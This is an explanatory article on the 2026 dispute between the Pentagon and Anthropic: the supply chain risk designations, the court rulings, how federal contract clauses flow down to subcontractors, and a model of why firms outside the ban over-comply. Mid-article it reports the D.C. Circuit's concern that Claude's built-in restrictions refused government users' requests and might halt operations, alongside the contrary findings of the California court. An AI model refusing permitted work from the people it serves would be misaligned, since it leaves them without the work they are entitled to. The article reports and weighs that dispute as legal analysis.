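# How regulatory ambiguity spreads through the customers of a restricted AI vendor

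## What did the US government order against Anthropic, and what is over-compliance?

Anthropic is an American AI company whose main product is Claude, a family of large language models that businesses and government agencies use to write software, analyze documents and answer customers. In March 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, or the Department of War in its own documents that year) designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets a US agency exclude a supplier's products from its systems and contracts. Days earlier, President Donald Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. As of September 2026, Anthropic was the first and only American company to have received the designation, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, the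 Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of one of the resulting lawsuits.

An imaginary insurer with no government contracts is about to sign for a claims assistant built on Claude in the first week of March. No order forbids the purchase. But the insurer's lawyers have read Hegseth's post, which bars every "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, and they are not sure the insurer falls outside it, because it may insure a shipyard or hope to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, assured customers on March 5 that the vast majority of them were unaffected (Amodei 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*), but a cautious lawyer will not rely much on the vendor's own reading, so the insurer delays signing.

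Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that more than one hundred enterprise customers had contacted it about the orders, expressing "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". The judge listed this among the undisputed facts in the court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The figure is limited as evidence because it comes from Anthropic, counts inquiries rather than lost sales, and does not separate firms with military work from firms without.

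### What counts as over-compliance

The insurer is a downstream adopter, meaning a firm that uses a vendor's model directly or inside another company's product. Anthropic is the restricted vendor, meaning that a government has barred its products from some uses or buyers. "Sanctioned" would be imprecise, since Anthropic is on no financial sanctions list. The insurer hesitates because of regulatory ambiguity, which is doubt about whom a rule covers, what it forbids or how the government will enforce it. Its lawyers are unsure whether the ban covers it. Firms that plainly work for the Pentagon were instead unsure what the ban required, and their trade associations told the court that members had "no clear guidance" on what to do about products that already contained work made with Anthropic's help. Enforcement was also unclear, because Hegseth's post named no penalty for a contractor that did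 not comply.

A firm over-complies when it gives up lawful business to avoid the risk of breaking a rule. The rule must have permitted the purchase, and the firm must have been willing to make it if the rule had never existed. A contractor that removes Claude from a Pentagon intelligence system because the designation requires it is complying with the rule. A retailer that switches to a cheaper model when its contract ends is responding to price, even if it leaves in the same week as the designation. The insurer over-complies if it delays or abandons its purchase only because of the orders.

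All three departures look alike in a vendor's accounts, so they are easy to confuse. Anthropic has said that it could lose "multiple billions of dollars" of 2026 revenue. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, that forecast assumes that the full restrictions stand and that Anthropic can do no business with federal agencies or defense contractors. It is therefore mainly an estimate of the revenue Anthropic would lose from customers obeying the restrictions, and a poor guide to over-compliance.

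It can be hard to tell whether an actual case is over-compliance. The same judgment describes an Anthropic partner, with a multi-million-dollar annual contract, that switched to a competing model to service a contract with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA was not involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but the President had told every agency to stop using Claude, and the FDA's parent department had announced that it was disabling its enterprise version. The partner was therefore probably meeting its customer's new requirements.

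Legal reach is the conduct a restriction forbids, and perceived reach is the conduct firms believe or fear it forbids. Timing complicates the comparison. A military contractor that cut every tie with Anthropic in early March was following the plain words of Hegseth's post. Later that month, a government lawyer told the court that contractors would not lose Pentagon work for using Claude on other work, a concession that appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. In August the judge struck down that part of the post. In hindsight the contractor gave up lawful business, but it is fairer to say that it obeyed an order from the Secretary of Defense, given what it could know at the time.

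A related term from banking is de-risking, in which a bank ends or restricts relations with whole groups of customers instead of judging each one's risk. De-risking is over-compliance when the bank drops lawful customers it would otherwise have kept. An AI buyer would be doing the same if it had a standing policy against any vendor in a dispute with the government, regardless of the buyer's own exposure.

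### The two usage limits

The Pentagon and Anthropic had worked together for more than a year before their dispute. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since November 2024, at first through the data-analysis company Palantir, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. A Pentagon agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the contract terms included usage limits, which are an AI vendor's bans on certain uses of its model.

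In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits and let the department and its contractors use Claude for "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put such a term into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its limits and kept two:

- no lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could pick out a target, decide that the conditions for attack are met and launch the strike by itself;
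- no mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's argument was mostly about reliability. In emails to the Pentagon, where Under Secretary Emil Michael was handling the negotiation, Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law never addressed, and Anthropic feared that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. The company also said that removing these limits would contradict its founding values. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and he offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

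The Pentagon would not let a supplier add its own limits to those the law already places on the military. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that the military needs full access to any model inside its sensitive systems, and that operational control belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". In a memorandum of March 2, Michael presented the issue as a security risk, writing that a hostile vendor could disable a model or change its behavior during a military operation. He also wrote that Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit, and that an Anthropic executive later questioned the use of Claude in an actual operation.

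Two of the three D.C. Circuit judges who heard the case found this reasonable. In the majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas stressed that Anthropic builds some restrictions into Claude itself, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract limits covered an ongoing overseas operation then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) quoted Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

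Judge Rita Lin, who heard the parallel case in California, thought almost no evidence supported the sabotage theory. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. The two limits are contract terms that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce. The refusals the government cited in her court involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before any of the orders, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation. On March 4, two days after writing his memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

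Lin's evidence fully answers the concern that Anthropic would tamper with a model already in use. It is a weaker answer to Katsas's worry, which includes the possibility that a model trained with restrictions before delivery would refuse a task at the wrong moment. The natural way to address that risk is to test models before deployment, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers do with each new Claude model. Lin noted that the government's record contained no explanation of why such tests would be inadequate. The government also conceded in her court that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so distrust of the company is the only ground specific to Anthropic.

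Nobody in either case denied that the Pentagon may buy its AI from other vendors. The dispute is over the further steps it took, and it was these that frightened Anthropic's other customers.

### From the ultimatum to the rehearing petition

All dates below are in 2026. The litigation dates come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summaries of the California case and the Washington case, the latter titled *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The earlier dates come from Lin's judgment. A June export order that directly restricted two AI models is a separate matter.

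- February 24: Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk. Alternatively, Hegseth warned, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act and compel the company to supply Claude without limits.
- February 26: Amodei refused in a public statement.
- February 27: At 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, Trump posted his order to federal agencies, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase Claude out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.
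- March 3: Hegseth signed two letters designating Anthropic under two different statutes. The company received them the next day.
- March 9: Anthropic filed two lawsuits, one in the federal trial court in San Francisco and one in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.
- March 26: Lin issued a preliminary injunction against Trump's order, Hegseth's post and one of the two designations.
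- April 8: The D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. The Volokh Conspiracy, in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), reprinted the order. The judges set the financial risk to one company against court management of the Pentagon's AI supply during an active conflict. Contractors could now use Claude, but not in their work for the Pentagon.
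- August 27: Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had denied the company due process, and she set aside the designation before her along with the contractor ban.
- September 25: The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one.
- October 13: Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.

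The courts could reach opposite results because each reviewed a different designation under a different statute. The statute before Lin defines supply chain risk by what "an adversary" may do, while the one before the D.C. Circuit defines it by what "any person" may do. The courts also disagreed about motive. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and Katsas found that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

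Anthropic's petition argues that the Washington ruling exposes US businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind. The full court had not ruled on the petition by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably take the case. Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favor of the executive, which is a small sample. No settlement had been reported by late November. The government's appeal against Lin's injunction was still pending in October in the Ninth Circuit, the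 appeals court that covers California.

A week after Lin's judgment, a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that the administration was "not entirely aligned" on the company. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling had widened what can count as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain than before.

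## Which firms does the ban cover, and where is that unclear?

Between February 27 and March 5, 2026, the government issued five texts restricting Anthropic, which differ on who must comply and which uses they prohibit. Court rulings have since removed the widest of them. No restriction now in force covers a firm without Pentagon work, and a firm with Pentagon work may use Claude in the rest of its business. The scope of "Pentagon work" is less clear, especially when Claude is part of a product that a contractor's supplier bought from someone else.

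The first two texts are the social media posts by Trump and Hegseth. The next two are the March 3 designation letters. One relies on section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which concerns national security systems, and the other on section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The fifth is a March 5 memorandum from the Pentagon's chief information officer.

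| Text | Who must obey | What it forbids | Standing in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | Federal agencies | All use of Anthropic's technology, after a six-month phase-out for some agencies | Not in force: Lin blocked it in March and ruled against it in August |
| Hegseth's post | Every "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the military | Any commercial activity with Anthropic | Not in force, for the same reason |
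| Section 3252 letter | Pentagon buyers and their contractors | Anthropic products in national security systems | Not in force, for the same reason |
| Section 4713 letter | Pentagon buyers and their contractors | Anthropic products in Pentagon purchases of information technology | In force: the D.C. Circuit upheld it in September |
| Removal memorandum | Pentagon offices and, through their contracts, defense contractors | Anthropic products on Pentagon systems after 180 days, and in defense contracts | Unclear: Lin ruled against removal orders that relied on the section 3252 designation, but the other designation survives |

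### Where the five texts differ

Trump's order instructed agencies, so no private firm could violate it, but it still affected firms that had agencies as customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted a State Department instruction to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub", meaning as a subcontractor. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models. A contractor on such a project had to follow that instruction, whether or not Trump's order, which he gave in a social media post, had legal force.

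As of April, agencies had no government-wide instructions for carrying out Trump's order, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026). On April 3, after Lin's injunction took effect, the General Services Administration, which runs shared purchasing programs for the government, announced that it was restoring Anthropic's products to their earlier status.

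Of these texts, Hegseth's post placed by far the broadest restrictions on private firms. In March, Lin gave the example of a company that runs its customer service chatbot on Claude. Under the post, that company could not also be a defense contractor. Read literally, the post would also stop a military supplier from selling anything to Anthropic, including office space. Anthropic immediately replied that a section 3252 designation could cover only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. Venable, another law firm, quoted that statement in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*. The firm compared the post to the "Huawei ban" on Chinese telecommunications equipment, but noted that Congress had explicitly authorized that ban.

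The section 3252 letter is much narrower. It concerns "covered systems", which are classified systems and information systems for intelligence, military command, weapons and similar missions. The statutory definition excludes routine business systems such as payroll and logistics, and the Pentagon's purchasing rules also exclude equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract".

Of the two letters, only the section 4713 letter is still in force. It applies only to Pentagon purchases but covers many more products than the first. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) lists the "covered articles" as information technology in general, telecommunications, the processing of certain sensitive but unclassified information, and any product with "embedded or incidental information technology". The section 4713 letter would cover an ordinary payroll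 system that the Pentagon buys, but the first letter would not.

The removal memorandum gave Pentagon offices 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and networks. The chief information officer also wrote that the prohibition "applies to all" contracts with the defense industrial base, the Pentagon's term for the companies that supply it, and that officials should add it to current and future contracts. This went well beyond the national security systems in the section 3252 letter, but it was narrower than Hegseth's post because it dealt with the content of defense contracts, not a contractor's other business.

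In the second week of March, the five texts therefore supported three readings of the ban on a contractor's use of Claude. It could apply only to weapons and intelligence systems, to all Pentagon work, or to the whole company.

### What the government's lawyers conceded

The government gave up the broadest reading of the ban on March 24, at the hearing on Anthropic's request for an injunction. Its counsel agreed that the Pentagon would not terminate contractors for using Claude on non-military work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, counsel also agreed that the section 3252 designation did not stop a contractor from writing software for a national security system with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, under a general license. The designation barred Anthropic from serving as a prime contractor or as a subcontractor "in covered settings".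 According to Wiley's summary of the government's position, the designation applied only if Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on the specific project.

These concessions should have reassured most firms, but they had gaps. The Pentagon's counsel made them in court 25 days after Hegseth's post, which Hegseth never withdrew. The same counsel refused to accept a court order blocking the ban on commercial dealings and said the Pentagon "will take action as needed". Wiley also pointed out that the Pentagon could still use some other authority to tell contractors not to use Claude, even as a programming tool.

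The March concession about Claude Code also concerned only the designation that Lin later struck down, which was made under a different statute from FASCSA. The standard contract clause for FASCSA orders forbids a contractor to "provide or use" an excluded supplier's products in performing the contract. A programmer who writes Pentagon software with Claude Code is arguably doing that, and the concession does not cover use under this clause.

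In August, Lin ruled on Secretary Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which she called a "secondary boycott", meaning pressure on a company through the firms that trade with it. The government did not defend the ban and conceded that no statute supported it. It asked her to disregard the plain words of Hegseth's post, arguing that he had no authority to issue so broad an order and so could not have meant it. Lin took the post at face value. Hegseth had written it himself, it took effect immediately, and any company that dealt with both Anthropic and the Pentagon before the injunction had been violating it.

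She also described how the Pentagon could have enforced the ban without any statute. It has broad freedom to choose its contractors, so it could quietly deny future contracts to firms that kept buying from Anthropic. Although her ruling removes the order, a firm that relies on the ruling may still lose a later contract for buying from Anthropic and never learn why.

### What was left in September

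In early September, two senior officials gave opposite impressions of Anthropic's position. Curi (2026), in *Lutnick: Anthropic is "back on the right side" with Trump administration*, reported on September 2 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" and "They've done what we asked". The next day, according to Curi, Under Secretary Michael posted that Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk at the Pentagon "and for the Defense Industrial Base".

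Michael was right about the law. Lin had set aside one designation a week earlier, but the section 4713 designation remained in force, and Lutnick's department does not control Pentagon purchasing. However, Michael's wording was loose enough that a supplier could read "for the Defense Industrial Base" as covering all of a defense company's work, when the designation covers only its Pentagon work.

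The D.C. Circuit's September 25 ruling left that designation standing but did not undo Lin's August ruling against Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 letter. Defense contractors are therefore in the position MeriTalk described after the spring's split rulings: they may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but may use it in other contexts. The open questions are about the restriction on Pentagon work, and they depend on how a Pentagon restriction becomes part of a private contract.

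### How a clause travels down the supply chain

A federal agency has a direct contract only with its prime contractor. To reach the companies further down, it uses flow-down clauses, which are contract terms that a contractor must pass on to its subcontractors. The one for FASCSA orders is clause 52.204-30 of the federal government's purchasing rules, set out in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023). It works as follows:

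1. The Pentagon puts the clause in the prime contract. The prime contractor may then not supply, or use in performing the contract, any product from a source that an applicable order excludes. A "source" can be a supplier at any tier.
2. The prime contractor searches SAM.gov, the government's contracting database, for such orders, and repeats the search at least every three months.
3. The prime contractor copies the clause into its subcontracts and "other contractual instruments", including those for ordinary commercial products and services. Each subcontractor does the same with its own suppliers. The quarterly search is the only duty that does not pass down.
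4. If a new order could affect its supply chain, the contractor makes a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it has supplied or used anything from the excluded source.
5. If it has, or if a subcontractor at any tier notifies it of a case, it reports to the Pentagon within three business days, identifying the contract, the product and the supplier. Within ten more business days it describes its efforts to prevent any further use.

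A contractor can also ask for a waiver, which requires it to disclose the product and explain why it needs it.

A reasonable inquiry requires a firm only to look for information it already has about where its products come from. The clause expressly excludes any need for an internal or external audit. A software company that contracts with Anthropic clearly has that information, but a company three steps away may have nothing that mentions Claude, and the clause does not require it to investigate its suppliers' engineering.

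Under a companion provision in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a firm that submits a bid thereby certifies that it has made a reasonable inquiry and does not propose to provide or use products prohibited by FASCSA orders, according to an explainer in the National Law Review. "Use" here means use in performing that contract, so a firm whose marketing department uses Claude can truthfully make this certification.

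### Was the clause triggered?

Lawyers disagreed about whether any of these duties applied to Anthropic. The clause takes effect through a "FASCSA order", which it defines by citing a specific regulation. Mayer Brown's March 10 alert treated the section 4713 letter as such an order. Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Challenges DoW's Supply Chain Risk Designation* also did, and counted it as only the second ever, after one against the Swiss cybersecurity firm Acronis in September 2025. After Lin's injunction, A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* told contractors that some compliance duties persisted under section 4713. But Wiley wrote in April that the government had issued no FASCSA exclusion order against Anthropic or its products.

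Wiley's reading fits the clause better. Mayer Brown's *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that before a FASCSA order is issued, an interagency council normally assesses the risk, considers milder alternatives, notifies the supplier and makes a recommendation. Hegseth signed his letter on March 3, four days after announcing the designation. The letter relied on section 4713, which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its own purchases through "covered procurement actions". In April the D.C. Circuit told the parties to address whether the government had "directed or taken specific covered procurement actions against Anthropic".

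The timing of an order also makes it unclear which contracts the ban covers. Under the clause, an order issued after the Pentagon has invited bids applies to the resulting contract only if the Pentagon adds it by amendment or modification. But contractors must inquire and report even without a modification. On Mayer Brown's reading, a contractor that found Claude in its Pentagon work in March had to report it within three business days, even if its contract did not yet forbid the use.

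Wiley thought the reporting duty had not begun, but a contractor could still be bound in other ways. The Pentagon can modify the contract directly, as the removal memorandum told officials to do. Some defense contracts also contain an older clause, DFARS 252.239-7018, which requires the contractor to "mitigate supply chain risk". Mayer Brown warned that a contractor that kept using Claude under such a contract might be in breach even if no official had ordered it to stop. The DFARS clause is so general that a contractor would struggle to know when it had done enough to comply.

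### One product, three companies

Suppose a legal-software company builds a document-review tool on Claude and sells it to a law firm. One of the firm's clients is a contractor that makes radar for the Navy. The contractor has no dealings with Anthropic and may not know the tool exists.

If the law firm uses the tool to negotiate the contractor's office lease, none of the restrictions applies. The lease is part of the contractor's general business, not the work the Navy is paying for, so the law firm's work is not a subcontract and the clause does not pass down to the firm. Even Hegseth's post probably did not cover this chain, since the contractor bought nothing from Anthropic and the law firm sold nothing to the military. This is uncertain because he did not define "supplier".

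The answer may change if the contractor hires the law firm for something the Navy contract requires, such as clearing the licenses for software that will ship with the radar. That work could count as a subcontract. If it does, the contractor must put the clause in the engagement terms, and the law firm may not use the tool on that job if an applicable order exists. The law firm's inquiry would be short, because its paperwork from the software company probably names Claude. If its lawyers have already used the tool on the job, the law firm tells the contractor, and the contractor reports to the Pentagon.

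It is harder to say whether the clause also binds the software company. The law firm bought its subscription long before the radar job, for use with all its clients. The clause refers to contractual instruments "under the contract", which suggests that a general subscription is not one of them. On that reading, the software company has no obligation to the Navy. Even if it accepted the clause, it could keep selling its Claude-based tool to everyone else and either block the tool or offer another model for the radar job.

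The legal duty thus ends at the radar job. It can require the law firm to switch the tool off for one piece of work. Any of these companies might go further:

- The contractor could ask all its outside lawyers to confirm that they use no Anthropic products.
- The law firm could cancel its subscription because it cannot reliably keep one client's work separate from another's.
- The software company could replace Claude for every customer so that it can answer such questions with a plain no.

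The restriction requires none of these steps. They may still be rational, and even obligatory, for companies lower in the chain, since a client is entitled to set terms for its own lawyers. If the contractor makes its demand only because it fears the orders, it is over-complying, but the law firm agrees in order to keep a client.

The section 3252 designation would probably not have covered even the radar job. Anthropic is three steps removed from the contractor and is not a formal subcontractor on the radar, which put the job outside that designation by the government's account in court. It is unclear whether section 4713 covers the job, because its wording about "embedded" technology is broader.

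### What law firms told contractors

Law firms largely agreed that the statutes did not cover commercial use. Mayer Brown wrote on March 2 that FASCSA orders "are supposed to apply only to contractors' federal work". On March 10 it added that the Pentagon's notice to Anthropic did not purport to cover commercial contracts. Kilpatrick described the risk for contractors without Pentagon work as limited.

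The law firms were less sure that the government would stay within the statutes. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026), in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, an alert from Willkie Farr & Gallagher, wrote that Hegseth's post appeared to exceed section 3252 "but could be enforced informally". They could not rule out that the Pentagon would threaten to designate companies that kept dealing with Anthropic, even outside government work. Venable told contractors that they might receive guidance to cut ties with Anthropic on government-funded work "and potentially even commercial work". Neither firm claimed that such threats or guidance existed.

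Mortlock and colleagues told contractors to review their use of Anthropic's technology in government-facing products at once and to have alternatives ready. Mayer Brown advised them to check contracts for the two clauses, list every use of Claude in government work, look for formal instructions from the contracting officer or prime contractor, and record what a switch would cost, since the government might have to pay for it. It also advised them to consult counsel before taking steps that would be hard to reverse if a court threw out the designation. That was good advice, since one designation was blocked within weeks and the other was not.

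Although the designation "technically" covered only certain defense contracts, Mayer Brown told contractors to be ready for questions from their other government customers too. A contractor that follows this advice ends up with a tested replacement for Claude and a list of everywhere it uses Claude in government work. This preparation is sensible, and it also makes Claude easier to drop.

Client alerts are an imperfect guide to what lawyers told individual clients. They go to many readers with different exposure, and they describe what could happen without estimating how likely it is. They also help to win business, and Willkie's carries a notice that it may count as advertising. But the alerts reached the companies making the decisions. Anthropic submitted evidence in the California case that several law firms had sent alerts suggesting that Pentagon contractors "may be best served by reevaluating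 their relationship with Anthropic".

After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome wrote in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that steps contractors could take included "assessing whether to eliminate use of Anthropic products entirely". They advised government contractors only to consider this, and some may find that running one AI system for Pentagon work and another for everything else costs more than it is worth. The ruling did not require contractors to stop using Claude entirely. The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld covers Pentagon purchases, as it did in March, so contractors may still legally use Claude in their commercial business.

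## Why would a firm outside the ban stop buying?

A contractor might stop using Claude even in its commercial business, and a retailer with no government contracts might drop it altogether. A simple rule describes when. A firm keeps a restricted vendor as long as

A > (p × L) + C

- A is the vendor's yearly advantage, meaning what its product is worth to the firm beyond the next-best vendor's, after any difference in price. For a firm that already uses the product, A includes the cost of switching, spread over several years.
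- p is the perceived risk, meaning the firm's own estimate of the chance that the government will penalize it this year for keeping the vendor. If the government might penalize the firm even after a switch, only the difference between the two chances counts.
- L is the loss from a penalty. For a contractor this is mainly the military business it would forfeit.
- C is the yearly cost of checking where the product is in use and certifying the answer to customers and agencies.

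Ambiguity mostly raises p. A contractor that could read in one clear text that commercial use was safe would put the risk near zero, but in March 2026 it had to guess from five texts. Ambiguity also raises C, because lawyers need longer to interpret unclear rules. It can raise L too, since Hegseth's post specified no penalty and a cautious firm may plan for the worst. It has no immediate effect on A, because Claude was just as useful right after the designation.

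### A contractor and a retailer

In an invented example, a contractor earns $200 million a year from the military and uses Claude only in its commercial work, where Claude is worth $2 million a year more than the next-best model. The contractor sees a 2 percent chance that the Pentagon will take away its military business for using Claude. The expected loss is 2 percent of $200 million, or $4 million, which is twice what the contractor gains by choosing Claude over the next-best model. The contractor therefore drops Claude, even though it thinks the Pentagon is very unlikely to act.

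The contractor would be indifferent at a perceived risk of 1 percent, where the expected loss is $2 million. If checking and certifying cost $500,000 a year, the break-even risk falls to 0.75 percent. The general formula is (A − C) / L, where A is the annual benefit of staying with the vendor, C is the annual cost of checking and certifying, and L is the potential loss. Quiet denials of contracts leave few records, so a lawyer has little basis for choosing between an estimate of 0.5 percent, at which the contractor would keep buying, and one of 2 percent, at which it would stop.

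Revenue overstates the loss, because a contractor that loses $200 million of work also stops paying to do it. At a 10 percent profit margin, it loses $20 million a year and would keep Claude if the risk of losing the work were below 10 percent. But the Pentagon might exclude it for several years, which would increase the loss. The table leaves out the cost of checking.

| Firm (invented numbers) | Yearly advantage | Loss if penalized | Break-even risk | Decision at 2 percent risk |
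|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor counting one year's revenue | $2 million | $200 million | 1 percent | Leaves |
| Contractor counting one year's profit | $2 million | $20 million | 10 percent | Stays |
| Contractor counting five years' profit | $2 million | $100 million | 2 percent | Indifferent |
| Retailer with no federal revenue | $200,000 | None | None | Stays |

The retailer has no federal revenue to lose, so p × L is zero for any value of p, even if its lawyers badly misread the orders. If it stops buying, either Claude has lost its commercial advantage or the retailer has a reason other than fear of losing government contracts.

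### When vague rules make firms too careful

The contractor in the example makes a yes-or-no choice, but real firms can also choose how cautious to be. *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1984) analyzes that choice for firms and individuals who do not know exactly what standard a court will apply. It finds that uncertainty can lead them to do more than the law would ideally require (over-compliance) or less (under-compliance). Calfee and Craswell present the mathematics in a 1985 Federal Trade Commission working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, and in a 1986 article.

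Driving speed is a standard example. A driver gains B(x) from driving at speed x and imposes expected harm H(x) on others. At the best speed for society, x*, one more mile per hour adds as much harm as benefit. The law requires a "reasonable" speed, and the driver learns only after an accident what the court considers reasonable. F(x) is the chance that the court's limit turns out to be below x, which makes the driver liable for all the harm. The driver therefore picks the speed that maximizes B(x) − F(x)H(x), and drives more slowly than x* if

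F′(x*) × H(x*) > [1 − F(x*)] × H′(x*)

where the prime marks mean the change from one more mile per hour. The left side is what the driver saves because slowing down makes liability less likely. The right side is the part of the extra harm that the driver expects to escape paying for.

Suppose that at the best speed the expected harm is $100, one more mile per hour adds $4 of harm, and the chance of liability is 50 percent. Slowing down by one mile per hour costs the driver $4 in lost time, because benefit and harm change equally at that speed. It saves $2 in expected damages, half of the $4 reduction in harm. If it also cuts the chance of liability by 3 percentage points, it saves another $3, for a total of $5, and the driver slows down. If it cuts the chance by only 1 point, the total saving is $3, less than the $4 cost, and the driver speeds up instead. The result depends on how quickly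 extra caution lowers the chance of liability. Calfee and Craswell showed that over-compliance is likely in some cases where courts err equally in both directions, so it does not require courts to be too strict on average.

The amount of uncertainty also matters. Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, reproduced one of the 1986 article's simulations, in which the best choice is 500 and lower numbers mean more caution. When the standard deviation is 1, so that there is almost no uncertainty about the legal limit, the chosen level is 497. It falls to 407 when the standard deviation is 100, returns to 500 when it is 400, and reaches 626 when it is 1,000. Moderate uncertainty therefore produces the most caution. The results for very high uncertainty are less convincing because, as Raskolnikov points out, such wide distributions leave even a perfectly careful firm with a significant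 chance of liability. Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, a survey of this literature, also concluded that uncertainty generally leads to excess caution unless it is very great.

Two other legal scholars, Kahan and Grady, objected that a careless party often pays only for the harm that proper care would have prevented. Schwartz explains this with Kahan's example of a fence around a cricket ground. If a court requires eleven feet and the owner has built ten, the owner pays only for damage from balls that the extra foot would have stopped. That foot costs more than the damage it would prevent, so the owner builds the ideal ten-foot fence even if every court wrongly demands eleven. Calfee and Craswell's own equations give the same result, with uncertainty leading only to under-compliance when damages are limited in this way.

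The disagreement is about how large the penalty is for a slight violation. A contractor's penalty could be very large, since the Pentagon could decline to renew a whole contract because one team used Claude. This is close to a version of the model in which everyone found liable pays the same fixed amount, L. The contractor then gains by dropping any use of Claude that is worth less than L multiplied by the resulting fall in p, the probability of being found liable.

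For example, suppose the contractor's $2 million advantage is spread equally over ten departments. With $200 million at stake, a department should give up its $200,000 advantage if this lowers the firm's risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. That is probably true of an engineering department whose staff also work on military projects but not of marketing, so the contractor would stop buying for only some departments.

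A ban on "any commercial activity" removes this middle course. If one remaining subscription counts as a violation, a contractor that drops Claude in nine departments out of ten is still in violation, so it must either stop using Claude entirely or accept the full risk. Hegseth's post was dangerous to Anthropic's commercial sales both because it was broad and because it left contractors with this choice.

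Vagueness can also help the vendor. A software company several steps below a Navy contractor may keep using Claude on a military job because nobody can show that the clause applies to it, whereas a clear rule might have made it stop. Schwartz describes a separate group of models in which people can only obey or violate a rule. In those models, legal mistakes always reduce obedience, partly because courts sometimes punish people who obeyed. Likewise, contractors would have less reason to drop Claude if the Pentagon sometimes penalized those that had already dropped it.

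Firms have reason to dislike vague rules even when the rules barely change their behavior. A firm is penalized if it turns out to have broken the law but gains nothing by having stayed far inside it. Baker and Raskolnikov use this asymmetry in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* to explain why large, well-advised corporations will accept less favorable rules if the rules are clear. A contractor might therefore prefer a clear ban on some of its commercial uses to a general permission it does not trust.

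Over-compliance may also fade over time. According to Raskolnikov, lawyers tend to settle on a common reading of an uncertain rule, and clients then push them to approve cheaper, less cautious positions. A regulator can slow this by repeating that the law is still unclear. If this applies to the Anthropic dispute, contractors should have grown more relaxed in quiet months and more nervous after statements like Under Secretary Michael's September post.

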